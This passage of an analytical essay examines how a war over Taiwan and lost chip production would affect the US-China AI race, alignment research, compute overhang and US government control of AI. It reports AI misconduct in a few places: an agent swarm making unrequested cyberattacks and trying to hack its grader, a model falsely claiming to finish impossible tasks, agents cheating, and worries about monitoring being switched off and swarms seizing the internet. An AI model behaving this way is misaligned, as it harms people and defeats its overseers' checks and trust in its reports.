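An occupier could force engineers to come to work, but would find it much harder to make them do difficult work well. A fab can lose much of its output through small mistakes that are hard to tell from sabotage. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes how hostile the workforce might be. About a third of Taiwanese voters, or 6.5 million people, identify with the Democratic Progressive Party, and Beijing would probably threaten their political freedoms. In a 2024 paper that soon disappeared from China's internet,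 scholars at a think tank in the Chinese city of Xiamen admitted that opposition to unification had deepened and that many Chinese officials did not understand the island.

Engineers might become more cooperative over several years, since they have families to support and Beijing could offer high pay as well as threats. But by then the machines would be harder to maintain, and TSMC's former customers would be moving to newer processes elsewhere.

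Defense Priorities, an American think tank, calls captured fabs a "hollow prize". That seems right for chip production, but China could still learn from them. Its engineers could study process settings and defect records, take machines apart and question staff. Too few of SMIC's chips work, which is part of its problem, and some of this knowledge could raise its yield without any new EUV machines. Capturing the fabs wouldn't let China copy EUV machines quickly, because ASML's suppliers hold much of the necessary knowledge. According to the LessWrong post, the overall benefit would probably be small, since a few key people hold a lot of TSMC's expertise.

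Some American strategists have proposed destroying the fabs to keep them from China. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal suggested threatening this as a deterrent, and former national security adviser Robert O'Brien later compared destroying the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in the Second World War. But if China couldn't run the fabs, destroying them would do little to slow Chinese AI. It would also end any chance of restarting them for American customers after a settlement. Destroying them makes sense only if China could learn much more from them than seems likely.

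### Taiwan's chips as a bargaining counter

Even if China never entered the fabs, keeping them intact would give it something to trade for looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. The LessWrong post points out that if American leaders didn't expect very powerful AI soon, they might think they were giving up little, and might even welcome a new market for American companies.

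In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) describes how China could gain this kind of leverage without stopping production. In his version of a quarantine, nearly all airlines and shipping companies submit to Chinese customs checks because they can't get insurance otherwise. Their planes and ships first have to stop in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait. China could then let car chips through, hold up Nvidia's chips, and offer to release Nvidia's in return for concessions.

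A settlement could narrow the gap faster than destroying the fabs would. Suppose production resumes at its 2026 level of about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, with 60% going to the United States and 30% to China. If the United States started with 36 million and China with 5 million, the American advantage would fall from about sevenfold to less than fourfold in one year, a bigger change than two years without Taiwan's fabs would cause.

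This example assumes that China would buy the chips, but in 2026 it rejected most of the H200s available to it. Beijing might care more about chipmaking tools, which would help its own industry for much longer. A few dozen EUV machines, with ASML's engineers to maintain them, could matter more over ten years than millions of finished chips.

There is some evidence that Washington would consider such a deal. It already lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a tariff. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) reports that before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, people often described Taiwan as one more item to negotiate, alongside tariffs and rare earths. The article calls this a mistake, because China would gain control over the industry that American AI depends on. But a president facing a depression and a possible nuclear war could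 easily decide to make the deal anyway.

### Attacks on fabs and data centres

Either country could also attack the other's chip plants or data centres. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that the United States would bomb Chinese fabs, especially if TSMC's had already been bombed, and that China would launch cyberattacks on American fabs. If nobody could make chips any more, the United States might benefit from its larger existing stock.

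The effect of attacks on that stock is harder to judge. Suppose both countries attacked each other's data centres when the United States had 40 million H100-equivalents and China had 8 million. The American lead would stay at five to one if each lost half its stock, but would rise to nine to one if each lost 4 million. However, the largest American sites are well known and take years to build, so China might find it easier to do a lot of damage with a few successful attacks.

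All of this is conjecture. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf show that such sites can become targets in a war, but those sites were not on a nuclear power's own territory. Fear of nuclear escalation might limit both sides to cyberattacks and sabotage, which would probably cause shorter interruptions, but neither side could count on that restraint.

### A narrower gap or a wider one

A comment on the LessWrong post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* warns that if China caught up in compute by cutting off Taiwan's chips, neither country would have "a lead to burn" and so neither would have room to pause when it discovered that its AI was misaligned. On the figures above, China would need about seven years to catch up after destroying the fabs, even if its output doubled every year. A settlement or successful attacks on American data centres could cause this problem much sooner.

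A shrinking American lead could make both countries less careful, even if it never disappeared. Safety tests and monitoring use compute that could otherwise speed up development, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition between states can push such work aside. The pressure would be worse in wartime, because lost compute would be hard to replace and military leaders would want what remained for the fighting.

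If the United States restored its chip supply while China remained cut off, the widening gap might convince Chinese leaders that they would lose permanently, and they might attack American data centres before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues point to similar thinking in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so fear of a rival's breakthrough is clearly not enough on its own to cause one. But those decisions were about whether to start a war, and leaders already fighting one would have less reason to hold back.

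China might also see a private company's lead as an American military threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat humans at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to those of the United States. If the American government took over companies' chips during a war, it would be even harder to persuade China that the companies' AI was civilian.

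A narrower American lead seems more likely to make developers rush, while a wider one seems more likely to provoke an attack. There isn't good enough evidence to say which would be worse overall. Much would depend on how large each government thought the gap was, and both could be wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the quality of Chinese models, and how far China could slow chip production elsewhere, among questions that still need research. In a war, companies would probably publish less and spying would probably be harder, so each government would know even less about how close its rival was. A government unsure whether its rival was six months or two years behind would probably plan for six months.

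## Would the delay help alignment research?

A delay would help alignment only if it slowed alignment research less than it slowed progress in AI capabilities. A chip shortage alone would probably do that, because a lot of alignment work needs few chips. A war might not, because it could also take people and money away from safety teams.

### Work that needs time more than chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for more time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He was reacting partly to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. According to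 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

Amodei describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Researchers could keep studying these models during a chip shortage, since existing chips could still run them. Interpretability researchers might benefit most, because they could spend two years on a model that its developer would normally replace within months.

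Some alignment work also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. Alignment researchers have long distinguished this serial work from parallel work, which more people can finish sooner. Testing how models behave is mostly parallel, but finding the right concepts to describe what an AI system is trying to do is probably more serial. Someone has to develop an idea, discover where it fails and then find a better one.

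Suppose alignment requires 600 person-years of experiments and three theoretical advances that must come one after another and take two years each. A hundred researchers could finish the experiments in six years, and a thousand could finish them in about seven months. The theory would take six years in either case. If dangerous AI were five years away, hiring more researchers wouldn't get the work done in time, but a one-year delay could give them long enough to finish.

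The history of physics gives some support to this view. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Doubling the number of physicists might not have shortened that 18-year gap much.

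Epoch AI has proposed a similar limit on technological progress in general:

effective research input = min(raw input, input that researchers can use in parallel)

If a field has 100 units of staff and compute but can coordinate only 40 at once, losing half of them would not slow it. Alignment research might be in this position, and then a chip shortage would hardly slow it. But capability research might be too, in which case the shortage would delay frontier AI less.

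People who want a slowdown disagree about how much a year or two would achieve. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on the safety research. If he is right, the two or three years an invasion might add probably wouldn't be enough, but they could still help. For example, if alignment were equally likely to need any length of time up to ten years, each extra year would raise the chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points.

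### Alignment research uses chips too

Much of today's alignment research consists of training and testing models, so it competes for chips with an AI company's other work. Few companies publish the share of compute it receives. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they should, and includes internal figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, while research and development done by AI itself used about 12%.

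The 6% figure is one company's own estimate for a single week, and other developers' figures may be quite different. Staffing seems similarly lopsided, though the evidence is rougher. In an April 2026 opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson estimated that investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" next to spending on capabilities.

If Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12% during a shortage, its other research would lose only about 6% of its compute. Replacing the growth that safety teams would otherwise have had would be much harder. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If safety's compute grew at that rate, it would be 16 times larger after two years. If Anthropic's research compute stayed flat instead, the company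 would have to give safety 96% of it to provide as much.

Alignment researchers might not need all of that growth, though. Like capability researchers, they could still run about as many experiments on frontier models during a freeze, because the models wouldn't get much larger. They would mainly miss out on new kinds of experiments that need much more compute than they have today.

A freeze would put more pressure on everyday safety measures. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A company whose compute grows fourfold a year adds that much in under two months, but during a freeze it would have no growth to offset the overhead. A company that couldn't buy more chips would be strongly tempted to turn off the monitoring, which would free about a sixth of the chips used for monitored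 work.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

A chip shortage would hurt alignment research much more if AI systems did most of it, as is true of capability research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much alignment research AI can already do.

They asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common failures in small open models. The failures were:

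- deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants
- power seeking, social bias and privacy violations
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads

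Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate evaluator tested the trained model, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

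On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 out of 100 would score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

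Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't entirely fair. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the comparison used only the best one. It is still impressive that the agents did just as well when they chose their own research direction as when they started from a human idea.

In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the alignment of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

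This kind of research could easily continue through a chip shortage. The study examined 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, training them would take about 800 chip-hours, or roughly a month on one chip, not counting the compute for testing or for running the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150. Even if scarcity made agents ten times more expensive, they would cost about a quarter as much as the people.

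Harder problems could need far more compute. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. If each of 150 attempts at a fix needed 1,000 chips for two days, the total would be 7.2 million chip-hours, compared with about 75 for the same number of half-hour attempts on one chip. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers can get feedback more easily.

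Bowkis and colleagues think this difference in feedback is a serious problem for automated alignment research. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. AI systems may be especially bad at this because their training rewards research that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people miss. Current models already give some reason for concern. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. In the study by Chen and colleagues, reviewers caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts.

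A chip shortage might improve some alignment research, because fewer AI systems would be producing papers and people would have more time to check each one. But if AI systems stopped improving, they would be less help with difficult theoretical work, which could be where alignment research needs them most.

### When a delay helps

The arguments about serial research and scarce chips matter only through their effect on two rates. Suppose a disruption lasts D years, during which capabilities advance at a fraction x of their normal pace and alignment at a fraction y. Dangerous AI arrives D × (1 − x) years later than it would have, but alignment researchers lose D × (1 − y) years of normal work. The net gain for alignment is the difference:

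D × (y − x)

This assumes that dangerous AI doesn't arrive before the disruption ends. The delay helps if y is larger than x. If y is smaller, people have more time but end up less prepared.

The table gives an example with invented rates. Dangerous AI would normally arrive in three years, while alignment needs four years of normal work. A war halves the pace of capability progress for four years, which delays dangerous AI by two years.

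| | No war | War, alignment at 80% of normal pace | War, alignment at 40% of normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI arrives after | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Alignment work done by then, in normal years | 3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Is alignment ready? | No | Yes | No, and it is further behind than without a war |

If a disruption reduced only the supply of chips, it would probably slow alignment research less than capability research. Suppose half of alignment research depends on new chips and slows as much as capability research does, while the other half continues as before. If capability research ran at 50% of its normal pace, alignment research would run at 75%. Over a four-year disruption, alignment would then make three years of normal progress while capabilities made two. Alignment would end up worse off only if something else slowed it more than it slowed capability research.

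The figure for x has to include all capability research, because delaying only the large training runs achieves very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, postponing one of these runs by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A chip shortage would cause a longer delay because it would also limit experiments and other research, which used far more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

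### Safety teams in wartime

There seems to be no direct evidence of how a war would affect alignment teams, so this part of the argument is extrapolated from peacetime. Amodei imagines a slowdown in which companies keep their staff, money and chips and choose to spend more on safety, but a war could deprive them of all three.

It wouldn't take much to cancel the benefit. In the example where alignment runs at 75% of its normal pace, losing a third of its researchers would slow it to 50%, assuming progress is proportional to staff. Capabilities would also be running at 50%, so alignment would gain nothing from the delay.

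Alignment research could lose staff and funding. A government might want alignment researchers to work on cyber defence or military systems, and a company trying to catch up with a rival might move them to capability research. A financial crash would also threaten their jobs, since alignment research brings in little revenue directly. If Anthropic failed, the company that took over its rented chips might not hire its alignment researchers to do the same work. Independent research groups often rely on donations from people who made their money in technology, and a crash would make those donors poorer.

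A war might bring more money to some safety work. Governments would want to stop spies from stealing models, and commanders would want AI systems that follow orders and don't fail unexpectedly. Both goals overlap with alignment, and better monitoring of agents would help with both. But commanders would have less reason to pay for research into whether a much more capable system would still be safe several years later. Wartime secrecy could also prevent researchers from checking each other's results.

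A shortage might free up some capability researchers who no longer had chips for their training runs. A few might move to alignment, but most would probably try to get more out of the remaining compute, since that would be extremely valuable to their employers.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why the use of the remaining chips matters so much. In the model, an AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator limits how much customers can lose. Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

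These probabilities are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. But they suggest that extra safety compute can achieve a lot even when capability research doesn't slow down. A war would slow capability research without providing extra safety compute. That compute would have to come from customers or capability research when both were already short of it.

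Governments seem unlikely to make that choice. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both reactions came in peacetime, a few months after the two countries had agreed that AI safety was important. Neither government is likely to be more open to a slowdown while fighting the other.

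### Why a later year may be worth more

The same delay could help alignment research much more at one time than at another. Amodei thinks the slowdown some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Suppose 20% of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to the first dangerous ones, compared with 80% of what they learn from the generation just before those. A year of experiments just before dangerous AI arrives would then be worth four times as much as a year of experiments now. Alignment researchers would probably also have more colleagues and better AI assistance by then, and company leaders might be more willing to listen to them.

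This applies less to serial theoretical work, some of which doesn't require advanced models. If a theory needs ten years to develop, an extra year is equally useful whenever it comes, and anyone who starts only when the danger is close will run out of time.

A chip freeze would mostly give alignment researchers more time with the models that existed when it began. They might get no extra time with the more dangerous models built later, and could get less if progress sped up once chip supplies recovered.

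A deliberate slowdown could be timed for when the extra time would be most useful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause but suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. An invasion could cause a much longer delay, but its date would probably depend on Taiwan's politics and the readiness of China's army, not on the state of alignment research.

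The delay could also come too late. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, an invasion in 2028 or 2029 would begin when AI systems could already do enormous damage. Gan notes that slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to develop but also exposes people to each level of capability for longer. A freeze after the invasion would delay systems that are even more dangerous, but the existing ones would still be running on tens of millions of chips during a war.

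## Would progress jump when chips returned?

Progress probably wouldn't jump when chips returned. To catch up quickly after a two-year halt, developers would need several times as many new chips a year as they were getting before the halt, and even undamaged fabs couldn't make that many. The main exception would be if AI systems had taken over most AI research by the time the chips came back.

### The argument from the pause debate

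Compute overhang is unused room for rapid scaling that builds up during a slowdown and that developers can use when it ends. People mostly worry about it as a side effect of deliberately pausing AI. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Scott Alexander surveyed the resulting debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He explained that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would progress "in one giant jump" afterward as every company rushed to use them. Alexander still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

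Nora Belrose gives a fuller version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Engineers make complex systems safe by noticing a failure, correcting it and trying again. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers have time to do this, and they can use well-tested models to help align the new one. After a jump, they might face a system too capable for them to correct. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. She thinks ending a pause in stages would only partly help, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

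Her estimate of the overhang is based on how much computation a dollar buys, which doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. After a ten-year pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster, but effective compute now grows about 15-fold in a single year. After a two-year pause, they would run only 1.7 times faster. Most of the overhang from a pause today would come from the number of chips companies bought during the pause.

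One much higher estimate, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk*, multiplies gains from chips (64 times), algorithms (64 times) and spending (8 times) to get a jump of about 32,000 times after a three-year pause. Three years of normal growth would multiply effective compute by only about 3,400, so on this estimate a pause would leave AI far ahead of where it would have been without one. The commenter also assumes three generations of Nvidia's gaming chips in three years, but these usually come about two years apart.

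The post argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs, including chips, research, data centres and trained staff. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so companies couldn't do it all at once when the pause ended. Commenters replied that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. That reply is stronger now than in 2023, since serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

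Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that progress would jump. A training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the company did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better models also bring in money and attract researchers, which help produce the next model. A company that resumed training after a long pause would have missed these benefits, however many chips it had.

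### Why losing chips is different

Under a ban on training, chips would keep accumulating. After two years at the recent growth rate, the world would have about six times as much compute, and developers could train on it as soon as the ban ended. At current rates, that much extra compute is equivalent to about eight months of normal AI progress.

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the few chips still being made would add only about two weeks of progress over the same period. Stein-Perlman makes the same distinction, saying that overhang clearly doesn't apply to raising the cost of compute. Destroying a fab is an extreme case of raising that cost.

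However, *Against argument from overhang risk* concedes that a sharp spike in progress would be much less surprising if the slowdown before it had held back only one input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued. A chip shortage is close to this case. But chip supply would also have to return quickly, which could happen after a blockade but not after the destruction of the fabs.

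### What could pile up without chips

In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls how suddenly the World Wide Web spread in the 1990s, which was possible because many people already had computers and modems. After a chip shortage, AI companies would similarly already have users, data centres and better methods when new chips arrived.

Developers would use most algorithmic improvements immediately, though. Only methods that, like the Transformer, work best at larger scale would be left to adopt when chips returned. There might be few of these if, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, researchers discover less while compute stalls.

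Chip designers could also keep working. If computation per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, the first new fabs could start with designs about 1.7 times as good as prewar ones. This is probably optimistic, since engineers learn a lot from making each generation and would have to adapt their designs to whichever fabs survived.

Some dies might be waiting for packaging. In the earlier example, Arizona makes dies for 100,000 AI chips a month, but plants outside Taiwan can package only 10,000. After 18 months, TSMC would have stored enough dies for about 1.6 million chips. If a new plant then raised packaging capacity to 200,000 chips a month, and there was enough memory, output would be double Arizona's normal rate for 16 months. If each chip were as powerful as Nvidia's average 2026 chip, the stored dies would add about 6 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the stock at the end of 2026.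 The extra chips would matter a lot to the companies that got them but wouldn't bring the world close to its old trend.

The amount of money available for chips when supply returned is harder to predict. Cloud companies with few chips to buy might save a lot of cash, but a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* doubts that the industry's current companies and financing would survive a pause, even if existing models kept running. A war that also caused a financial crash would be harder on them. Even companies with enough money couldn't get large amounts of compute immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time it needs to get more.

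Governments might pay for so many replacement fabs that the world eventually had more capacity than before the war, especially if Taiwan's fabs restarted too. Even that wouldn't cause much of a jump. If chip output reached twice its pre-war level when the stock of compute was 1.5 times its pre-war size, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in a year, well below the old rate of 2.5-fold.

### Have other technologies caught up?

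AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A good example would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's main input had kept improving. It found no good examples. The table shows the cases that came closest, along with nuclear power, which the study uses for comparison.

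| Technology | What interrupted progress | What happened next | How well it fits a loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | The Second World War; little progress from 1939 to 1963 | Two years of very fast gains from jet engines, ending short of the old trend | Partly; the cause came from outside, but engines kept improving |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–33 | Americans drank less than before the ban | Poorly; it was a ban, and good data on production costs are missing |
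| Optical cables | The next generation needed three technical changes at once | Rapid growth back to the old trend | Poorly; the delay came from the technology itself |
| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | New designs brought rapid gains | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Nuclear power | Stricter safety rules after the 1960s | Costs rose, and the rules remained | Poorly; nobody has tested what would happen if the rules ended |

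Land speed records are the best evidence for catch-up, but few people were trying to break them, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the records had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner. Engineers could also use engines the aircraft industry had already developed. AI companies would have no other industry to get chips from, because AI is the main reason for making them.

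A comment on the LessWrong version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggests warships as a better example. A 1922 treaty limited the great powers' navies until 1936. By the commenter's count, the American fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from the equivalent of 7.3 large aircraft carriers to 61.2. The study's author replied that the data on total naval tonnage were too unreliable to test the idea. Another commenter pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have had far fewer by 1945 if there had been neither treaty nor war.

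The carriers are better evidence of how much a wartime government can raise production than of overhang. A government could fund fabs with the same urgency, but fabs, unlike shipyards, would have to wait for machines that only one company in the world can make.

Past interruptions to chip production are the closest comparison, although they were much smaller than the loss of Taiwan would be. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped a major fab owned by the chipmaker Renesas, output took about six months to return to its earlier level. It took about three months after a fire stopped part of the same site in 2021. Fabs normally run day and night, so they have little spare capacity to make up for lost wafers. A fab that restarted after a blockade would probably have the same problem.

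A commenter on the AI Impacts site objected to the historical study on the grounds that research limits most technologies, whereas compute may limit AI, and compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the study to a ban on training. The objection is much weaker for a chip loss, because compute would then be scarce and expensive.

AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. That explanation wouldn't apply to a war, because a new fab's chips would go on sale as soon as they were ready, whatever governments thought about AI. But AI Impacts also warns that investors and researchers leave a field that seems to have no future, and that researchers take longer to come back. A long chip shortage could have both effects.

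### Three paths after a two-year halt

On the earlier estimate, a two-year halt in compute growth would leave AI about 1.6 years behind its old trend. The table compares three ways the next three years could go, where a year of normal progress means 15-fold growth in effective compute.

| Path once chips return | Delay five years after the halt began | Progress in the steepest year | Growth in effective compute that year |
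|---|---|---|---|
| The old rate, from the lower level | 1.6 years | 1 normal year | 15-fold |
| Faster, regaining the old trend by year five | None | 1.5 normal years | About 63-fold |
| Half the old rate | 3.1 years | Half a normal year | About 4-fold |

On the fast path, AI catches up at a steady rate. If it instead returned to its old trend within one year, as people fear would happen after a ban, it would make 2.6 years of normal progress in that year.

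Even the gentler version could be bad for safety. Suppose that without the halt, dangerous AI would have arrived four years after the halt began, and that the models from the last two years before it would have been the most useful for alignment research. On the fast path, dangerous AI arrives only four months late, and those last two years of progress take about 16 months. Researchers would have longer to study older models but eight months less to study the most useful ones.

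But there would be too few chips for the world's stock of compute to return quickly to its old trend. To do so by year five, it would have to grow about 4.6-fold in each of the three remaining years. In the first of those years, that would take six times as much new computing power as was added in the best year before the war. Growing at the old rate would take two and a half times as much as in that best year, and growing at half the old rate would take about the same amount. Undamaged fabs could probably match the best prewar year after a blockade.

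After an invasion, compute might grow at less than half the old rate, since chip production could take five to ten years to return to its pre-war level. If compute barely grew for five years, AI would be about four years behind, although moving existing chips into training could make up some of that delay.

Slow growth is also the safest of the three paths. In 2026, after that year's AI incidents, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argued for stretching 2025's progress over five to ten years. Nobody would need to decide when to end such a slowdown, so progress would not suddenly jump. If a chip loss halved the rate of progress, the same progress would take only two years, a much smaller slowdown than the post proposed.

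Automated research could change this, because each new chip could also run more AI systems that do research. If this raised algorithmic progress after the halt from threefold to tenfold per year, AI would advance slightly faster than its old rate even if compute grew at only half its usual pace. If the process became self-sustaining as the chips arrived, the fastest year of progress could be much faster than any in the table.

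## Would war put AI under an emergency state programme?

A war over Taiwan would probably put frontier AI under much closer government direction. The US government seems more likely to ration chips and sign contracts with one or two favoured companies than to build a single state laboratory. This could protect the most advanced AI work from the worst of the chip shortage, but fewer people would be able to check whether that work was safe.

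### From shortage to state control

A state programme is AI development that a government directs, funds or commandeers, usually for security reasons. A chip shortage could lead to one in four steps:

1. New chips become so scarce that AI companies, weapons makers and every other buyer are competing for a fraction of the old supply.
2. The government rations what is left instead of letting the highest bidder have it.
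3. The armed forces and intelligence agencies come first, because they want AI for cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning.
4. Officials decide that the remaining compute is too valuable to divide among competing developers, and they concentrate it in a few laboratories through contracts, mergers or seizures.

The first three steps are likely in any long war, and AI companies could survive them fairly easily. If the armed forces took 5% of the AI compute in the United States at the end of 2026, they would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than OpenAI was using a year earlier, and enough to run existing models on a very large scale.

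The fourth step requires leaders to believe that better AI could decide the outcome of the war or the peace after it. Some already talk this way. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

### Legal powers

The main American tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Three parts of it remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Officials give these orders a priority rating and can set their delivery dates. With a rated order, the Pentagon could buy Nvidia's next 100,000 chips ahead of Microsoft, or perhaps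 buy computing time in Microsoft's data centres ahead of Microsoft's other customers.

Before using these powers, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI chips would easily pass this test after the loss of Taiwan. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but this would hardly matter in a war because the president can declare the emergency himself.

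Title III of the US Defense Production Act covers loans, subsidies and promises to buy, which could pay for new fabs. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies and arrange voluntary agreements between them. Such an agreement can protect companies from antitrust lawsuits, so rival AI developers could pool their research without merging.

The DPA doesn't let the government seize a data centre. Its power to requisition property expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. The Supreme Court had blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills a year earlier, during the Korean War. A separate law on military conscription still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a military order, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and nobody has tested it on a data centre or an AI laboratory. The government also can't use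 the DPA to compel SK Hynix to ship memory chips from South Korea.

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) must be renewed regularly, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The DPA was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Trump used it on 22 October to support oil projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least its funding powers seem to be in force. In a war, Congress would surely renew the rest.

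China's government has broader powers. Its 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, and its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. The Communist Party also has committees inside large technology companies. Beijing could therefore merge its AI developers faster than Washington could, and with less risk of a court stopping it, but it would have much less compute to give them.

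### How far Washington had gone by late 2026

In November 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train models and run AI agents for science. Within a month, 24 organisations had agreed to collaborate, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. These organisations kept control of their own models and chips, but the government could use the mission to run a larger programme.

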